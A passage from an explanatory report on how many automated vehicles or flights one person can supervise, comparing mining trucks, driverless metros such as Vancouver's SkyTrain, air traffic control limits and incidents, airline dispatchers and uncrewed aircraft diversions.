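A mine can change its roads to suit its trucks. Komatsu asks customers for wide, well-kept roads, fixed routes and as few manned vehicles as possible, and it recommends Y-shaped junctions because trucks can take them without losing speed. A robotaxi company has to make its cars cope with whatever junctions a city has, but a mine can remove a difficult junction so that no truck needs help there again. Such changes let one person handle more trucks even if the software doesn't improve.

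Keeping the public off the site also gives the controller more time to respond. A stopped truck delays the trucks behind it, but it doesn't block public traffic such as ambulances. Each minute of delay costs the mine money, so controllers are still under pressure, but a slow response is rarely dangerous in itself.

Observers told the BBC that Rio Tinto has spent several billion dollars automating its Pilbara operations, in return for safer work and a productivity gain that the company puts at about 15 percent. Mines also have to train everyone who enters the area, and training doesn't prevent overconfidence. In January 2018 the driver of a light vehicle went through a junction less than 10 metres from a turning truck and did not give way or report the incident. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, which it might not have done on a wet road.

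Some newer sites are giving up part of this separation. One mine that needed to convert 82 trucks decided to run driverless and manned trucks together during the conversion, because its routes were too complicated to divide between two fleets. The system treats the manned trucks as if they were driverless, but the controller has to give them different instructions. Chirgwin found that running both at once added to the workload. A mine that mixes its fleets may therefore need more controllers for the same number of trucks.

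## How can a small control room run a driverless railway?

A driverless metro can run dozens of trains with about five people in its control room, because computers drive the trains and keep them apart. As in a mine, the operator owns the route and decides who may use it. But a metro train carries passengers, who sometimes get off when it stops between stations.

### What the computers do

An international standard grades railways by how much work staff still do. At Grade of Automation 1 (GoA1), a driver drives, while the signalling sets a safe route and keeps trains apart. At GoA2, the system accelerates and brakes the train, and the driver watches the track and the doors. GoA3 trains have an attendant but no driver, and GoA4 trains need no staff on board. *Automated metros*, from the international association for public transport (UITP), reports 80 GoA4 lines in 48 cities at the end of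 2020.

*Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reproduces the standard's list of 12 basic functions. At GoA4 the technical system performs 11 of them. The twelfth, detecting and managing emergencies, may still involve staff in the control centre.

A GoA4 line has three layers of control. Train protection stops a train from going too fast, leaving with its doors open or entering track that another train occupies. Automatic driving starts the train, stops it at stations and operates the doors. Supervision monitors the trains and equipment and keeps the service to its timetable. METRO Magazine described this arrangement in Copenhagen, and SkyTrain, Vancouver's driverless metro, has a similar one. Three synchronised computers make the safety-critical decisions in each of SkyTrain's five territories,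 according to its operator, TransLink. Controllers route and monitor trains through a separate supervisory system.

An accident in 2014 tested how much the trains depend on control room staff. At 12:12 pm on 21 July, an electrician's screwdriver caused a short circuit that cut off the room's radio, phones, cameras, lights and most of its screens. Trains kept carrying passengers for 13 minutes without a collision, according to McNeil Management Services' *SkyTrain Service Disruptions on July 17 and July 21, 2014* (2014), an independent review that TransLink requested.

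### What is left for the controllers

Controllers still help protect people on the track. In TransLink's *Step inside the SkyTrain Control Centre* (2023), Ron Wainwright, a manager there, describes people sitting on the platform edge at night with their legs hanging over the track. They don't set off the automatic emergency stop, so a controller who sees them on camera has to keep trains away.

An alarm interrupted Wainwright's interview. Sensors at Royal Oak station had detected something moving from the end of the platform towards the tracks. The communications operator called out the location, and the colleague controlling that part of the line saw a train approaching and applied its emergency brakes. The camera then showed birds. The control room sent an attendant to check anyway, and the communications operator apologised to the passengers on the train.

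Most of the other work concerns passengers, power and delays. When someone has a seizure on a train, the communications operator calls an ambulance and tells passengers on other trains why they are waiting. Controllers then work out a temporary service around the stopped train, usually by running trains in both directions on the other track. They have to keep this service simple, because passengers wouldn't understand some of the patterns the trains could run.

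The control room is busier between about 12:30 and 4:30 am, when there are no passengers. More than 100 maintenance workers may be on the tracks, and controllers have to keep trains away from them and turn off the power where they are working. The number of trains per controller is therefore a poor guide to workload, because it is lowest when controllers have the most to do.

### Five desks and 69 trains

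Three operators control SkyTrain's trains, each responsible for part of the network. Other staff handle power and communications. If each of those two jobs takes one person, the room has five people on duty. Staffing stays the same day and night, although the number of trains drops from 69 at the peak to about 45 afterwards.

The Copenhagen Metro had at least five people in its control room during the morning and evening peaks, according to Cox's *Copenhagen Metro* (2014). Cox was then operations manager at the company that developed the system. The control room jobs today are traffic controller, passenger information operator and supervisor, according to Metro Service's *Working in the Control Room*.

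| | Copenhagen, 2014 | SkyTrain, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the control room at the peak | at least 5 | about 5 |
| Trains | 34 in the fleet | 69 in service |
| Trains per person in the room | 7 at most | about 14 |
| Trains per person controlling trains | not given | 23 |

SkyTrain's ratio is twice as high, but its controllers don't necessarily work harder or have better software. Both control rooms need someone to talk to passengers whether 20 trains are running or 70, so a larger network spreads fixed jobs like this one over more trains. Copenhagen's figure includes trains that were in the workshop or waiting for the next peak.

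Staffing these rooms takes many more people than the table shows. Copenhagen employed about 30 control room staff to keep at least five on duty at peak times. A GoA4 line can also require more control centre staff than a line with drivers. Klemenz and Norrenbrock (2014) assumed this when they compared costs in *Automated Metros*.

### The people who can reach a train

Most of the staff who replace the drivers work outside the control room. Copenhagen's metro had about 90 stewards, who checked tickets and helped passengers while patrolling about three stations each. They were supposed to reach any incident in less than ten minutes. Cox warned that this depended on keeping them spread out, especially at shift changes, when they tend to gather in one place. When the metro first opened, stewards rode on the trains to deal with breakdowns quickly. They moved to patrolling stations as the trains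 became more reliable.

SkyTrain's attendants do similar work and can also drive a train from on board. In 2014 they spent some of their time on false alarms. Sensors at the stations were so sensitive that a train passing over a soft drink can might set them off, and an attendant had to inspect the track before service could resume. There were about 450 alarms a month, and each took from 3 minutes to more than 15 to clear.

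About 15 alarms a day, at ten minutes each, add up to two and a half hours of work, which one person could finish in a morning if every alarm came from the same platform. SkyTrain had 33 stations along 49 km of line, so it needed attendants spread across the network. The number of attendants depended mainly on how far apart the stations were and how quickly someone had to arrive, neither of which the offered-load formula includes.

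Driverless operation saves less labour than the control room ratio suggests. Transport Infrastructure Ireland's *The Benefits of Automation* (2020), an adviser's paper on Dublin's planned MetroLink, estimates that GoA4 needs 35 to 45 percent fewer people than GoA2 in train and station jobs. The paper promotes automation, so the real saving may be smaller.

### Two shutdowns in one week

SkyTrain had about one attendant or field supervisor on duty for every 1.3 trains in July 2014, but that was too few when all the trains stopped at once.

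The first shutdown began at 4:38 pm on 17 July, when a circuit board failed in a computer controlling part of the network. Trains in that area lost contact with the computer and stopped, as they should. The board was more than 20 years old, and the newer spares had different connectors, so technicians took a board from a training simulator. The computer was working again by 7:50 pm, but service didn't return to normal until 10:33 pm.

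It was over 20°C outside, and the older cars had no air conditioning. After about half an hour, passengers started prying the doors open and walking to stations along elevated tracks, beside electrified rails, according to infonews.ca's *SkyTrain requires millions in upgrades to prevent system-wide shutdowns*.

Each time passengers walked out of a train, they made the situation worse for everyone else. When sensors detected an open door, controllers had to assume that people were on the track, so they cut the power to that section. Without power, staff could not drive the trains there to a station. The ventilation in those trains also stopped, which gave more passengers a reason to leave.

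An attendant reached the first train after 24 minutes. But a safety rule allowed staff to drive only one train manually at a time, so an attendant who had reached a train might still have to wait before driving it. If each move took five minutes, the twentieth train would wait more than an hour and a half. Some passengers waited nearly two hours.

The second shutdown came four days later, after the electrician's accident. The trains were still running, and one control room screen still showed this, but the staff dealing with the emergency assumed everything had stopped. At 12:25 pm they reset the main power panel, thinking it could do no further harm. This cut power to the computers that protect the trains, and every train on the network stopped. If the staff had known trains were moving, they could have used an existing procedure to bring each one to a station first.

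The computers were running again by 1:13 pm. Staff then had to drive nearly 60 trains to places where the system could recognise them, which took about four hours. Extra controllers would have made little difference because the system accepted only one train at a time. SkyTrain's 1994 software upgrade had left out an automatic restart function that was already available. Vancouver's newer Canada Line had automatic restart.

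Passengers again began leaving the trains after about half an hour. This time the door alarms and public address system had failed too, so controllers could not tell who was on the track or ask people to stay on board. They cut power to the whole network. Clearing the trains and checking the tracks took three hours.

Nobody was injured in either shutdown. The trains stopped safely, but the passengers' safety then depended partly on their own good sense and on daylight, so McNeil Management Services seems generous in taking the lack of injuries as evidence of the system's focus on safety. The review recommends lights along the walkways, because an evacuation on a winter evening could have been harder.

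### What changed after the shutdowns?

The review recommended that staff be able to reach a station within about ten minutes and a stopped train within about 20, before passengers start to leave. This is realistic when one train breaks down. In a complete shutdown, about half of the trains would be at platforms and around 30 would be between stations, and 45 people couldn't cover all of those trains and the 33 stations at once.

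The review estimated that meeting these targets would cost about 1 million Canadian dollars a year, compared with almost 20 million for a member of staff on every train. The cheaper option would provide far fewer than one person per train. Two other recommendations would probably help more in a complete shutdown. Letting staff drive several trains at once would cost almost nothing and take two months to introduce. An automatic restart would cost about 5 million dollars and take three years, but could save most of the hours spent putting trains back into the system.

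TransLink (2014) accepted all 20 recommendations, at an estimated total cost of 71 million dollars. By the time of the review, it had already stopped allowing work on critical control equipment while passengers were travelling and had begun making announcements to stranded passengers every two or three minutes. The review warned that passengers would soon lose patience if they kept hearing the same message.

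### What an operator has to prove before staff leave the train

Britain's guidance, published ten years after the SkyTrain shutdowns, covers several of the same problems. The operator has to show that the whole system is at least as safe as one with human drivers and signallers, but the guidance sets no maximum number of trains per controller.

Much of the guidance deals with when a train may move. An unattended train at a platform can't leave until the system confirms that the doors are locked, no emergency alarm is active and nothing is in the way. If a train stops because it has detected an obstacle, a qualified person has to record the suspected cause and how staff resolved it before letting the train continue. After a break of more than 24 hours in unattended running, a train without passengers has to check the line first.

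The requirements beyond the technology itself are most extensive for a stranded train. The operator needs an evacuation plan for every part of the line that states how long each evacuation will take and works at least as well as having staff on board. Controllers must be able to talk to passengers in every carriage for as long as the worst foreseeable incident might last, even after a power or control failure, a requirement SkyTrain would not have met on 21 July.

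An unauthorised door opening must also stop the train, alert the controllers and turn off the electricity. This protects people on the track, but it could start the same chain of events as in Vancouver if staff take too long to arrive, so the evacuation times in the plan are as important as the door sensors.

Dublin's planners expect controllers to be able to evacuate a train without staff at the scene. After stopping nearby trains and turning off the power, they would lower a ramp at one end of the train, guide passengers with announcements and watch them on camera. One controller could probably do this for one train. If 30 trains were stranded, five people would have to evacuate them in turn, unless staff reached some first. For this reason, all of MetroLink's operational staff would learn to drive a train manually.

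### Automation can add to controllers' work

Automating trains doesn't necessarily make the control room's job easier. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), written for Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, describes a simulation of the busy Dutch line between Hoofddorp and Weesp via Schiphol Airport. The 26 participants were 13 traffic controllers, who set routes and handle incidents, 6 network controllers, who reschedule or cancel trains, and 7 drivers. The automated trains ran at GoA2, so they still had drivers.

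Each team dealt with late trains and then with a larger disruption, in which police held a train at Schiphol and a set of points failed elsewhere. The teams handled both situations first with ordinary trains and then with automated ones, and rated their workload on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average workload | Late trains: ordinary | Late trains: automated | Disruption: ordinary | Disruption: automated |
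|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The increase was statistically significant when trains ran late but not in the larger disruption. It came mostly from a mismatch between the automated trains and the control room's existing methods. Dutch traffic controllers normally deal with a late train by changing when they set its route, without changing the timetable. The automated trains follow the planned times, so a network controller has to change the timetable instead. The software in the simulation didn't detect or resolve conflicts between trains, so people had to do that too.

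The automated sessions always came second and repeated the problems from the first sessions, and participants said that already knowing the problems made the work easier. The true increase in workload could therefore be larger than the rated increase. On the other hand, participants had only brief training on the new functions, and the simulator had technical faults. The researchers consider the system too immature to use the results in a business case. The Dutch controllers found it unacceptable for daily use in its current form, but better planning software might remove much of the extra work.

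The same report includes a survey of 519 people from 23 European countries. When asked which grade they would find most acceptable, 47 percent chose GoA3, with an attendant on board, 36 percent chose GoA2, and 7 percent chose GoA4. The researchers recruited people through social media and a paid panel, and almost half lived in southern Europe, so the percentages may not represent Europeans as a whole.

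People also use trains they wouldn't choose in a survey. Copenhagen's driverless metro carries 370,000 passengers a day, according to Metro Service's *About us*. But passengers have some reason to want staff on board. Klemenz and Norrenbrock, who favour automation, say staff wouldn't make trains more reliable but could significantly increase passengers' safety in an emergency.

### Ore trains on open track

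Freight trains have no passengers who might walk out. Rio Tinto carries iron ore from its Pilbara mines to port on a mostly driverless long-distance railway, which it runs from the same centre in Perth as its trucks. The BBC gives a ratio for the truck controllers but not for the train controllers.

A stopped ore train can wait much longer for help than a full metro train. It may have to, because a long railway through remote country can't have a steward every few kilometres. Someone still has to go out and repair the train, and that person needs protection from other trains.

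Shane Roulstone, a union official, told the BBC that in May 2024 a driverless train ran into the back of one that had broken down. Workers repairing the front of the broken-down train got away before the collision but were shaken.

Train protection should make such a collision impossible. Either it failed or the moving train was running in a mode that bypassed it. Roulstone doesn't say which, or what the controllers in Perth could see, or whether anyone had closed the track behind the broken-down train. On SkyTrain, a controller blocks the track before workers step onto it, so no train can enter. Under Britain's guidance for passenger lines, unattended trains should normally stop running wherever people have to work near them.

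## How does aviation already limit how many flights one person handles?

Air traffic control protects controllers from overload mainly by limiting how many aircraft reach them at once. A railway can stop its trains when the control room falls behind, but an aircraft in flight can only circle, burning fuel. Traffic managers therefore forecast each controller's traffic hours ahead. When they expect too much, they divide the work among more controllers or keep some flights on the ground.

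### What each flight adds to the work

A sector is a block of airspace with its own radio frequency and its own controller or small team. In a team of two, the tactical controller talks to the pilots and keeps their aircraft apart. The planning controller agrees with controllers in neighbouring sectors how each incoming flight will cross the boundary. One person can do both jobs when traffic is light.

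Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* breaks this work down for an easyJet flight from Athens to Milan that crosses two sectors. EUROCONTROL coordinates air traffic across Europe. Each sector's team receives the flight's details and checks whether its path conflicts with any other. The pilot calls on entering each sector and again before leaving it. A controller also clears this flight to descend from 38,000 to 34,000 feet and checks its level.

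Every flight brings these tasks, even when nothing goes wrong, whereas a robotaxi that has no trouble may need no help for hours. Conflicts between aircraft add more work, and checking for them can take more effort per flight as traffic grows, because ten aircraft form 45 possible pairs and 15 form 105.

### The American alert value

The FAA gives each sector a Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP), the number of aircraft above which software warns traffic managers. From 1995 until a change in 2018, the value depended on how long an average flight spent in the sector. The FAA's *Section 8. Monitor Alert Parameter* (2014), part of its Order JO 7210.3, contains the old table. These are some of its rows, with a calculation added:

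| Average flight time in the sector | Five-thirds of the minutes | MAP value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5 minutes | 8.3 | 8 |
| 7 minutes | 11.7 | 12 |
| 9 minutes | 15.0 | 15 |
| 11 minutes | 18.3 | 18 |
| 12 minutes or more | 20 or more | 18 |

Every value in the table is the flight time in minutes multiplied by five-thirds, rounded to the nearest whole number and capped at 18.

The order doesn't explain the factor of five-thirds, but the rule amounts to allowing 36 seconds of work per aircraft. A flight spends 540 seconds in a nine-minute sector, and 540 ÷ 36 = 15. If the sector always contains 15 aircraft, a new one enters every 36 seconds, and a controller who needs 36 seconds for each is always busy, which is an offered load of 1 in the terms used earlier for robotaxi assistants.

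Nobody could work like that for long, because it would mean handling 100 flights an hour, about twice the capacity that EUROCONTROL's researchers later calculated for busy European sectors. The MAP value was a ceiling for short peaks, and the order advised traffic managers to intervene mainly when they expected a sector to stay at or above it for more than about five minutes.

The cap of 18 matters only in large sectors. Without it, a sector that takes 20 minutes to cross could have 33 aircraft at once, although they would enter no more often than in a smaller sector. The cap presumably allows for the difficulty of keeping so many aircraft in mind, even when each needs little attention. People who watched simulated cars in Coventry reached a similar limit at a much lower number, though they had no problems to solve.

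The formula also treated every flight alike. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) criticises it for leaving out the workload and complexity of particular sectors and for not adjusting when these changed. The formula didn't cover sectors that staff often combined. The FAA replaced it with a workload-based model it developed with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The model sets a baseline for each sector, which staff can raise or lower during the day for reasons such as thunderstorms or a failed navigation aid.

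Exceeding the MAP value leads to a review, but the rule doesn't forbid the extra aircraft from entering. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) describes how the software declares an alert for any 15-minute period in which it predicts traffic above this value. A red alert means aircraft already in the air are enough to exceed the value, while a yellow alert means the excess depends on flights that haven't taken off yet.

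The current rule, the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, recommends looking one and a half to two and a half hours ahead. After a red alert, traffic managers must analyse the forecast, tell the affected controllers what to expect and recommend a response. They may decide that the sector can cope without intervention. They keep a record for 45 days, which includes the action to be taken, "if any".

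If a sector is regularly overloaded at the same time of day, triggering repeated alerts, its managers have to study the problem and may recommend redrawing the sector, spreading flights over other routes or asking airlines to change their operations. If they can't solve it themselves, a regional office has to send a draft action plan to the FAA's national command centre within 60 days of receiving their report.

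### Europe's 42-minute hour

Controller workload is the main determinant of sector capacity, according to *En Route Sector Capacity Model Final Report* (Welch, 2015). EUROCONTROL estimates that workload with software that runs a day's flights through a model of the sector and adds up the time each task would take. The software repeats the day several times with small random changes to entry times and aircraft performance, so the result doesn't depend too much on one day's traffic. At least two working controllers from each centre check that the model matches what they do.

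The sector reaches its theoretical capacity when the recorded tasks take up 70 percent of a controller's time, or 42 minutes in an hour. Russo explains that the other 18 minutes are for recovery and for work the simulation can't record as separate events, such as general monitoring of the radar screen.

Cummings and Mitchell also cited 70 percent as the point at which operators' performance drops, but their limit isn't interchangeable with EUROCONTROL's. EUROCONTROL chose its threshold by comparing its simulated tasks with exercises in which real controllers handled traffic, so a model that left out some of those tasks would need a lower threshold.

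*Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) examined how well the number of flights predicts this workload, using traffic from 4 July 2001 in 14 sectors run by the Maastricht control centre. Even within one sector, the same number of flights in an hour could produce quite different workloads, depending on how complex the traffic was.

A curve fitted to all the results gave an average capacity of 48 flights an hour. The researchers thought this was too optimistic, because controllers have to be ready for harder situations. When they refitted the curve using only the hours with more work than expected for their number of flights, the average fell to 44.

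The estimates for a single sector could differ much more. In one sector, the first curve gave 49 flights an hour and an analysis of the busiest hour gave 42, while the control centre had declared a limit of 33. Planners who used the first figure would have sent controllers almost 50% more flights than the centre considered safe. The workload in this study came from a simulation, so it shows how the mix of traffic changes controllers' tasks but not how well real controllers cope with them.

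Aircraft cruising at steady heights, well apart, need little from a controller beyond routine calls. A climbing or descending aircraft passes through the heights of others, so the controller must check more possible conflicts and give more instructions. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity*, an online aviation article, gives an illustrative limit of 20 aircraft for a sector with mostly overflights and 14 for one with many arrivals and departures. Workload in towers also varies with the kind of flight. ANACNA (2024), an Italian controllers' association, timed the work at Catania's tower separately for aircraft flying by instruments and those flying by sight, which would allow a tower to count them differently.

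An hourly limit can also miss a short peak. If 40 flights enter a sector evenly over an hour and each stays 12 minutes, the controller handles eight at a time. If 20 of them arrive in the first 15 minutes, the controller handles 16 at once, although the hourly total is the same.

European traffic managers therefore also use occupancy counts. *The EEC document*, a EUROCONTROL text that a member posted on a pilots' forum, describes these as counts of the flights in a sector during a period of chosen length, repeated at regular intervals. EUROCONTROL sets separate values for peak load and for the load a controller has to sustain. In one trial, it let traffic managers restrict flights by occupancy and optionally add an hourly limit.

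### More controllers or fewer flights

When forecast traffic exceeds a sector's capacity, managers can open another sector or restrict traffic. Splitting a sector gives each controller fewer aircraft but requires more coordination between controllers, as *ATM Sector Management* points out.

The benefit of splitting a sector depends on where the new boundary goes. Under the old American formula, a sector that took ten minutes to cross could have 17 aircraft at a time. Splitting it halfway along the route produced two five-minute sectors with eight aircraft each, or 16 in total. No more flights could get through, because each one now needed 36 seconds from each controller. If the sector was split by height instead, a cruising flight passed through only one half, and each half could have 17 aircraft.

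Real controllers may well spend less than 36 seconds on a flight that stays only five minutes, so the first kind of split probably helps a little. But the first call, the conflict check and the last call take just as long in a shorter sector. Splitting also takes time to organise, and for a surge of five minutes or less, opening and closing a sector would create more work than the extra aircraft do.

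Managers can also add a second controller to the existing sector. This planning controller takes over coordination and much of the search for future conflicts, which can help the tactical controller a lot. The second controller is unlikely to double the sector's capacity, because the pilots still share one frequency and only one person can speak on it at a time.

If there aren't enough controllers, or the sector is already as small as practical, managers have to reduce the traffic. They can send flights around the busy area, require larger gaps between successive aircraft, or delay departures. In Europe, the computer system described in EUROCONTROL's *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025) assigns delayed flights a take-off slot. Holding a plane at the gate costs the airline money and annoys passengers, but it uses almost no fuel and keeps the plane out of controllers' sectors.

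Managers therefore use the capacity figure to limit traffic as well as to set staffing. If a sector can accept 40 flights an hour and airlines have planned 46, managers must delay or reroute six unless they can open a second sector. Waymo could not limit demand in the same way during the San Francisco blackout, because most of the cars that would need help were already on the road when the requests multiplied.

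Air traffic managers also know about much of their traffic in advance, because airlines file flight plans. The protection is weaker once aircraft are flying. A storm that closes a route can push traffic into a neighbouring sector within minutes, and holding planes at the gate doesn't remove any already in the air.

### Überlingen: few aircraft, two workstations

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes. Two controllers in Zurich were on duty for that airspace, but one had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years when night traffic was light. The other was working at two workstations with separate radio frequencies.

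The controller had only a few aircraft, well below what one person can normally handle. But a delayed Airbus approaching nearby Friedrichshafen airport kept him busy at the second workstation. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual collision warning on his radar screen. He repeatedly tried to phone Friedrichshafen on a backup line that didn't work. Another controller, in Karlsruhe, saw the two planes converging but couldn't reach him by phone.

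The Zurich controller told the Russian crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Automatic collision avoidance systems on the two aircraft then told the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both planes descended.

Staffing was one of several causes. German investigators gave two immediate ones: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Russian crew kept descending against the instruction from their onboard system. The investigators also criticised the Swiss air traffic control company for not keeping every open workstation staffed through the night, and found that international rules on the onboard systems were incomplete and partly contradictory.

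A limit on flights per controller would not have prevented this accident, because the controller was already handling few flights. Nobody was watching the first screen while the controller dealt with the Airbus at the second. A separate rule on who covers each workstation, particularly during maintenance, would have addressed that.

### Washington: help was available

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet, American Airlines flight 5342, collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. One controller in the tower was handling both the planes using the runways and the helicopters passing through. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reconstructs how many aircraft were on his frequency, including planes on the ground:

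| Time before the collision | Aircraft | Of which helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

Twelve aircraft would have been three below the old alert value for a nine-minute sector, but this controller was fitting departures between arrivals on crossing runways while helicopters flew under the approach path. He told investigators he had started to feel "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. He would have asked for a separate helicopter controller if two more helicopters had called, but one left instead, and he continued without one.

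He spent 49 percent of the last 18 minutes speaking and listening on the radio, and 60 percent of the last two. EUROCONTROL's method also counts time spent on conflict checks, coordination and other tasks, so he was probably near or over its 70 percent limit. The comparison is rough, because the limit applies to a whole hour and EUROCONTROL developed it for area and approach control.

The tower had fewer controllers overall than its target, but the NTSB found that enough were on duty that night to staff both positions, so a staff shortage wasn't the reason they were combined. Three certified controllers were on a break. Under the tower's procedures, the helicopter position should normally be separate until 9:30 pm on weekdays, and the collision happened at about 8:48 pm on a Wednesday. A supervisor could combine the two positions at their discretion, and the positions had been combined since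 3:40 pm.

Investigators couldn't establish why the positions had been combined. In 2023 the tower had stopped requiring supervisors to log when they combined the positions, and in 2024 it stopped requiring them to record the reason.

The supervisor on duty that evening saw no need to separate them. He recalled "one helicopter at a time" in the hour before the collision, but there had been up to five. He had been supervising for almost two and a half hours without a break, which the investigators thought had probably made him less alert. Controllers are supposed to get a break after at most two hours, but supervisors had no such limit.

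The safeguard therefore depended on an overloaded controller asking for help or a tired supervisor noticing that he needed it. A fixed trigger might have worked better. If the tower had been required to open the helicopter position whenever the combined position reached ten aircraft, it could have called a second controller 13 minutes before the collision. This trigger is crude, because ten aircraft can be easy or very hard to handle, but it doesn't depend on anyone recognising their own overload.

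It is uncertain how much a second controller would have changed. The NTSB concluded that the helicopter "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory". It mainly blamed the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, hadn't reviewed it properly or acted on warnings, and relied too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. It listed the workload of the combined positions as an additional cause, along with the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors.

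The airport's limit on demand had also failed. In good weather, it accepted up to 36 arrivals an hour when planes were landing towards the north. In May 2023, the regional approach control centre asked to reduce this to 32, partly because airlines had switched to larger aircraft that often needed the main runway. The tower's operations manager told investigators that district management had called the request "too political". When the tower asked, approach controllers were supposed to leave four miles between arrivals so that other planes could take off in between, but they routinely left less.

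This affected the flight that crashed. The controller wasn't getting enough space between arrivals, and planes were waiting to depart from the main runway. So he asked flight 5342 to land on a shorter runway, whose approach crossed the helicopter route. Three weeks after the collision, the FAA cut the arrival rate to 30 an hour.

### Airline dispatchers

Dispatchers also look after many flights at once from an office on the ground. In the United States, a scheduled airline flight can't depart without a dispatcher's authorisation. The dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for planning the flight and deciding whether to delay or release it. During the flight, the dispatcher must monitor its progress, send the crew any information that affects safety, and cancel the flight or change its plan if it can't continue safely.

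Federal rules require dispatchers to hold a certificate and normally limit them to ten hours of duty at a stretch, but set no maximum number of flights per dispatcher. Instead, an airline must provide enough qualified dispatchers to keep proper operational control of every flight. How many flights each can follow depends on the routes, the weather and how much of the planning is done by software, so a single limit would be hard to justify. But outsiders can't easily tell whether an airline has enough dispatchers until something goes wrong.

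A dispatcher can follow many flights because the pilots on board deal with anything urgent, and because much of the work comes before take-off. The dispatcher can finish one flight's plan before starting the next, and if the work piles up, a flight that hasn't left can wait. Work on flights already in the air is harder to put off. If a thunderstorm closes a large airport, every flight heading there may need a new plan at the same time, and some have little spare fuel.

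In a February letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) compared robotaxi companies' remote assistants to dispatchers. Both influence a vehicle's journey from a distance, but only dispatchers belong to a regulated profession. The office complained that many remote assistants don't need a driving licence.

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, objected in the company's reply that dispatchers monitor a flight throughout, route it around weather and oversee its mechanical condition, while Waymo's assistants only answer requests.

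McNamara is right that the jobs are different, so a dispatcher's workload is a poor guide to how many cars an assistant can help. But the difference doesn't weaken Markey's argument for regulation. A dispatcher can't steer the aircraft either, and the captain can refuse a plan that seems unsafe, much as Waymo's software can reject advice. The government still requires dispatchers to prove their competence, because a bad plan can endanger a flight even with a good crew.

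## Where do these comparisons hold for uncrewed aircraft, and where do they fail?

Robotaxis, mine trucks and metro trains can usually stop and wait for help, and the aircraft in a controller's sector have pilots on board, but an uncrewed aircraft has neither protection. The table compares the industries on the four questions for testing a precedent, and on two more that matter especially in the air.

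| | Robotaxis | Mine trucks | Driverless metros | Air traffic sectors | Uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the person do? | Answers cars' requests | Plans trips, updates the map, answers the radio | Handles delays, passengers and emergencies | Instructs pilots and keeps aircraft apart | Is responsible for each flight and may also talk to controllers |
| How often is help needed, and for how long? | Companies keep this secret; often seconds | Every few minutes across the fleet | Rarely for driving, more often for passengers and alarms | Several calls for every flight | Little public data; radio calls take about 14 seconds |
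| What does the vehicle do while it waits? | Stops, ideally out of traffic | Stops on a reserved road | Stops on protected track | Keeps flying, with a pilot | Keeps flying and using energy |
| What if many need help together? | Cars can block streets | The mine loses production | Passengers may walk onto the track | Managers hold flights on the ground or open sectors | Every aircraft in the air has a deadline |
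| Who else shares the space? | The public | Trained people in equipped vehicles | Maintenance workers, and people at platform edges | Other piloted aircraft | Piloted aircraft, other drones and people below |
| Who can reach a stranded vehicle? | Field staff | Field crews | Attendants | Nobody, but the crew is on board | Nobody until it lands |

The last column covers very different aircraft. A delivery drone typically carries a parcel at low height for a few minutes. An uncrewed cargo plane needs a runway and shares controlled airspace with airliners. An air taxi carries passengers over a city, usually on battery power.

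### Twenty aircraft and one person

Suppose one person is supervising 20 aircraft when a storm closes their destination. Each aircraft has enough energy for another 20 minutes, and each diversion takes 90 seconds of the person's attention. Working one at a time, the person can complete 13 diversions before the energy runs out. The twentieth would not be finished until minute 30.

The offered load does not reflect this problem. If each aircraft needs such help once every five hours, the load is 20 × 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.1. The person is then busy only a tenth of the time on average, so a ratio of 1:20 looks very comfortable.

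Even 13 is too many, because an aircraft still has to fly to its new landing site after the person has chosen one. The number one person can save is:

(energy reserve − flying time to the new site) ÷ handling time

If the new site is eight minutes away, one person can handle (20 − 8) ÷ 1.5 = 8 aircraft, so the operator would need three people free at once for its 20 aircraft. Colleagues can help only if their own aircraft don't have the same problem, and a storm that closes one landing site may well close others nearby.

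The limit is less severe if the aircraft are at different stages of their flights. If five have enough energy for 20 more minutes, five for 30 and ten for 40, one person who always takes the aircraft with the least energy can divert all 20 in time. But that person must work for half an hour without a mistake or a pause, and the last aircraft lands with only two minutes to spare.

Longer reserves would also help, but the aircraft would have to carry more fuel or battery and less cargo. In San Francisco, cars blocked streets while they queued for remote help, but unlike aircraft, they could not fall on people while they waited.

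### When the aircraft can land itself

Automatic diversion and landing remove the limit on how many aircraft one person can save. If each aircraft picks a site and lands on its own, it no longer uses up its reserve waiting for a person to give it 90 seconds of attention. The person can check on the aircraft afterwards, as Pony.ai's assistant did with the cars in Beijing.

The next limit is landing space. A pad that accepts one aircraft every two minutes can take ten in 20 minutes, so the 20 aircraft need at least two pads within reach. They also need a way to avoid choosing the same pad at the same time.

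Some crewed aircraft can already land automatically without a remote pilot. On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine King Air landed itself near Denver after losing cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) reports this as the first emergency use of Garmin's Autoland. The Air Current explains that Autoland can start by itself after a long emergency descent, as it apparently did here.

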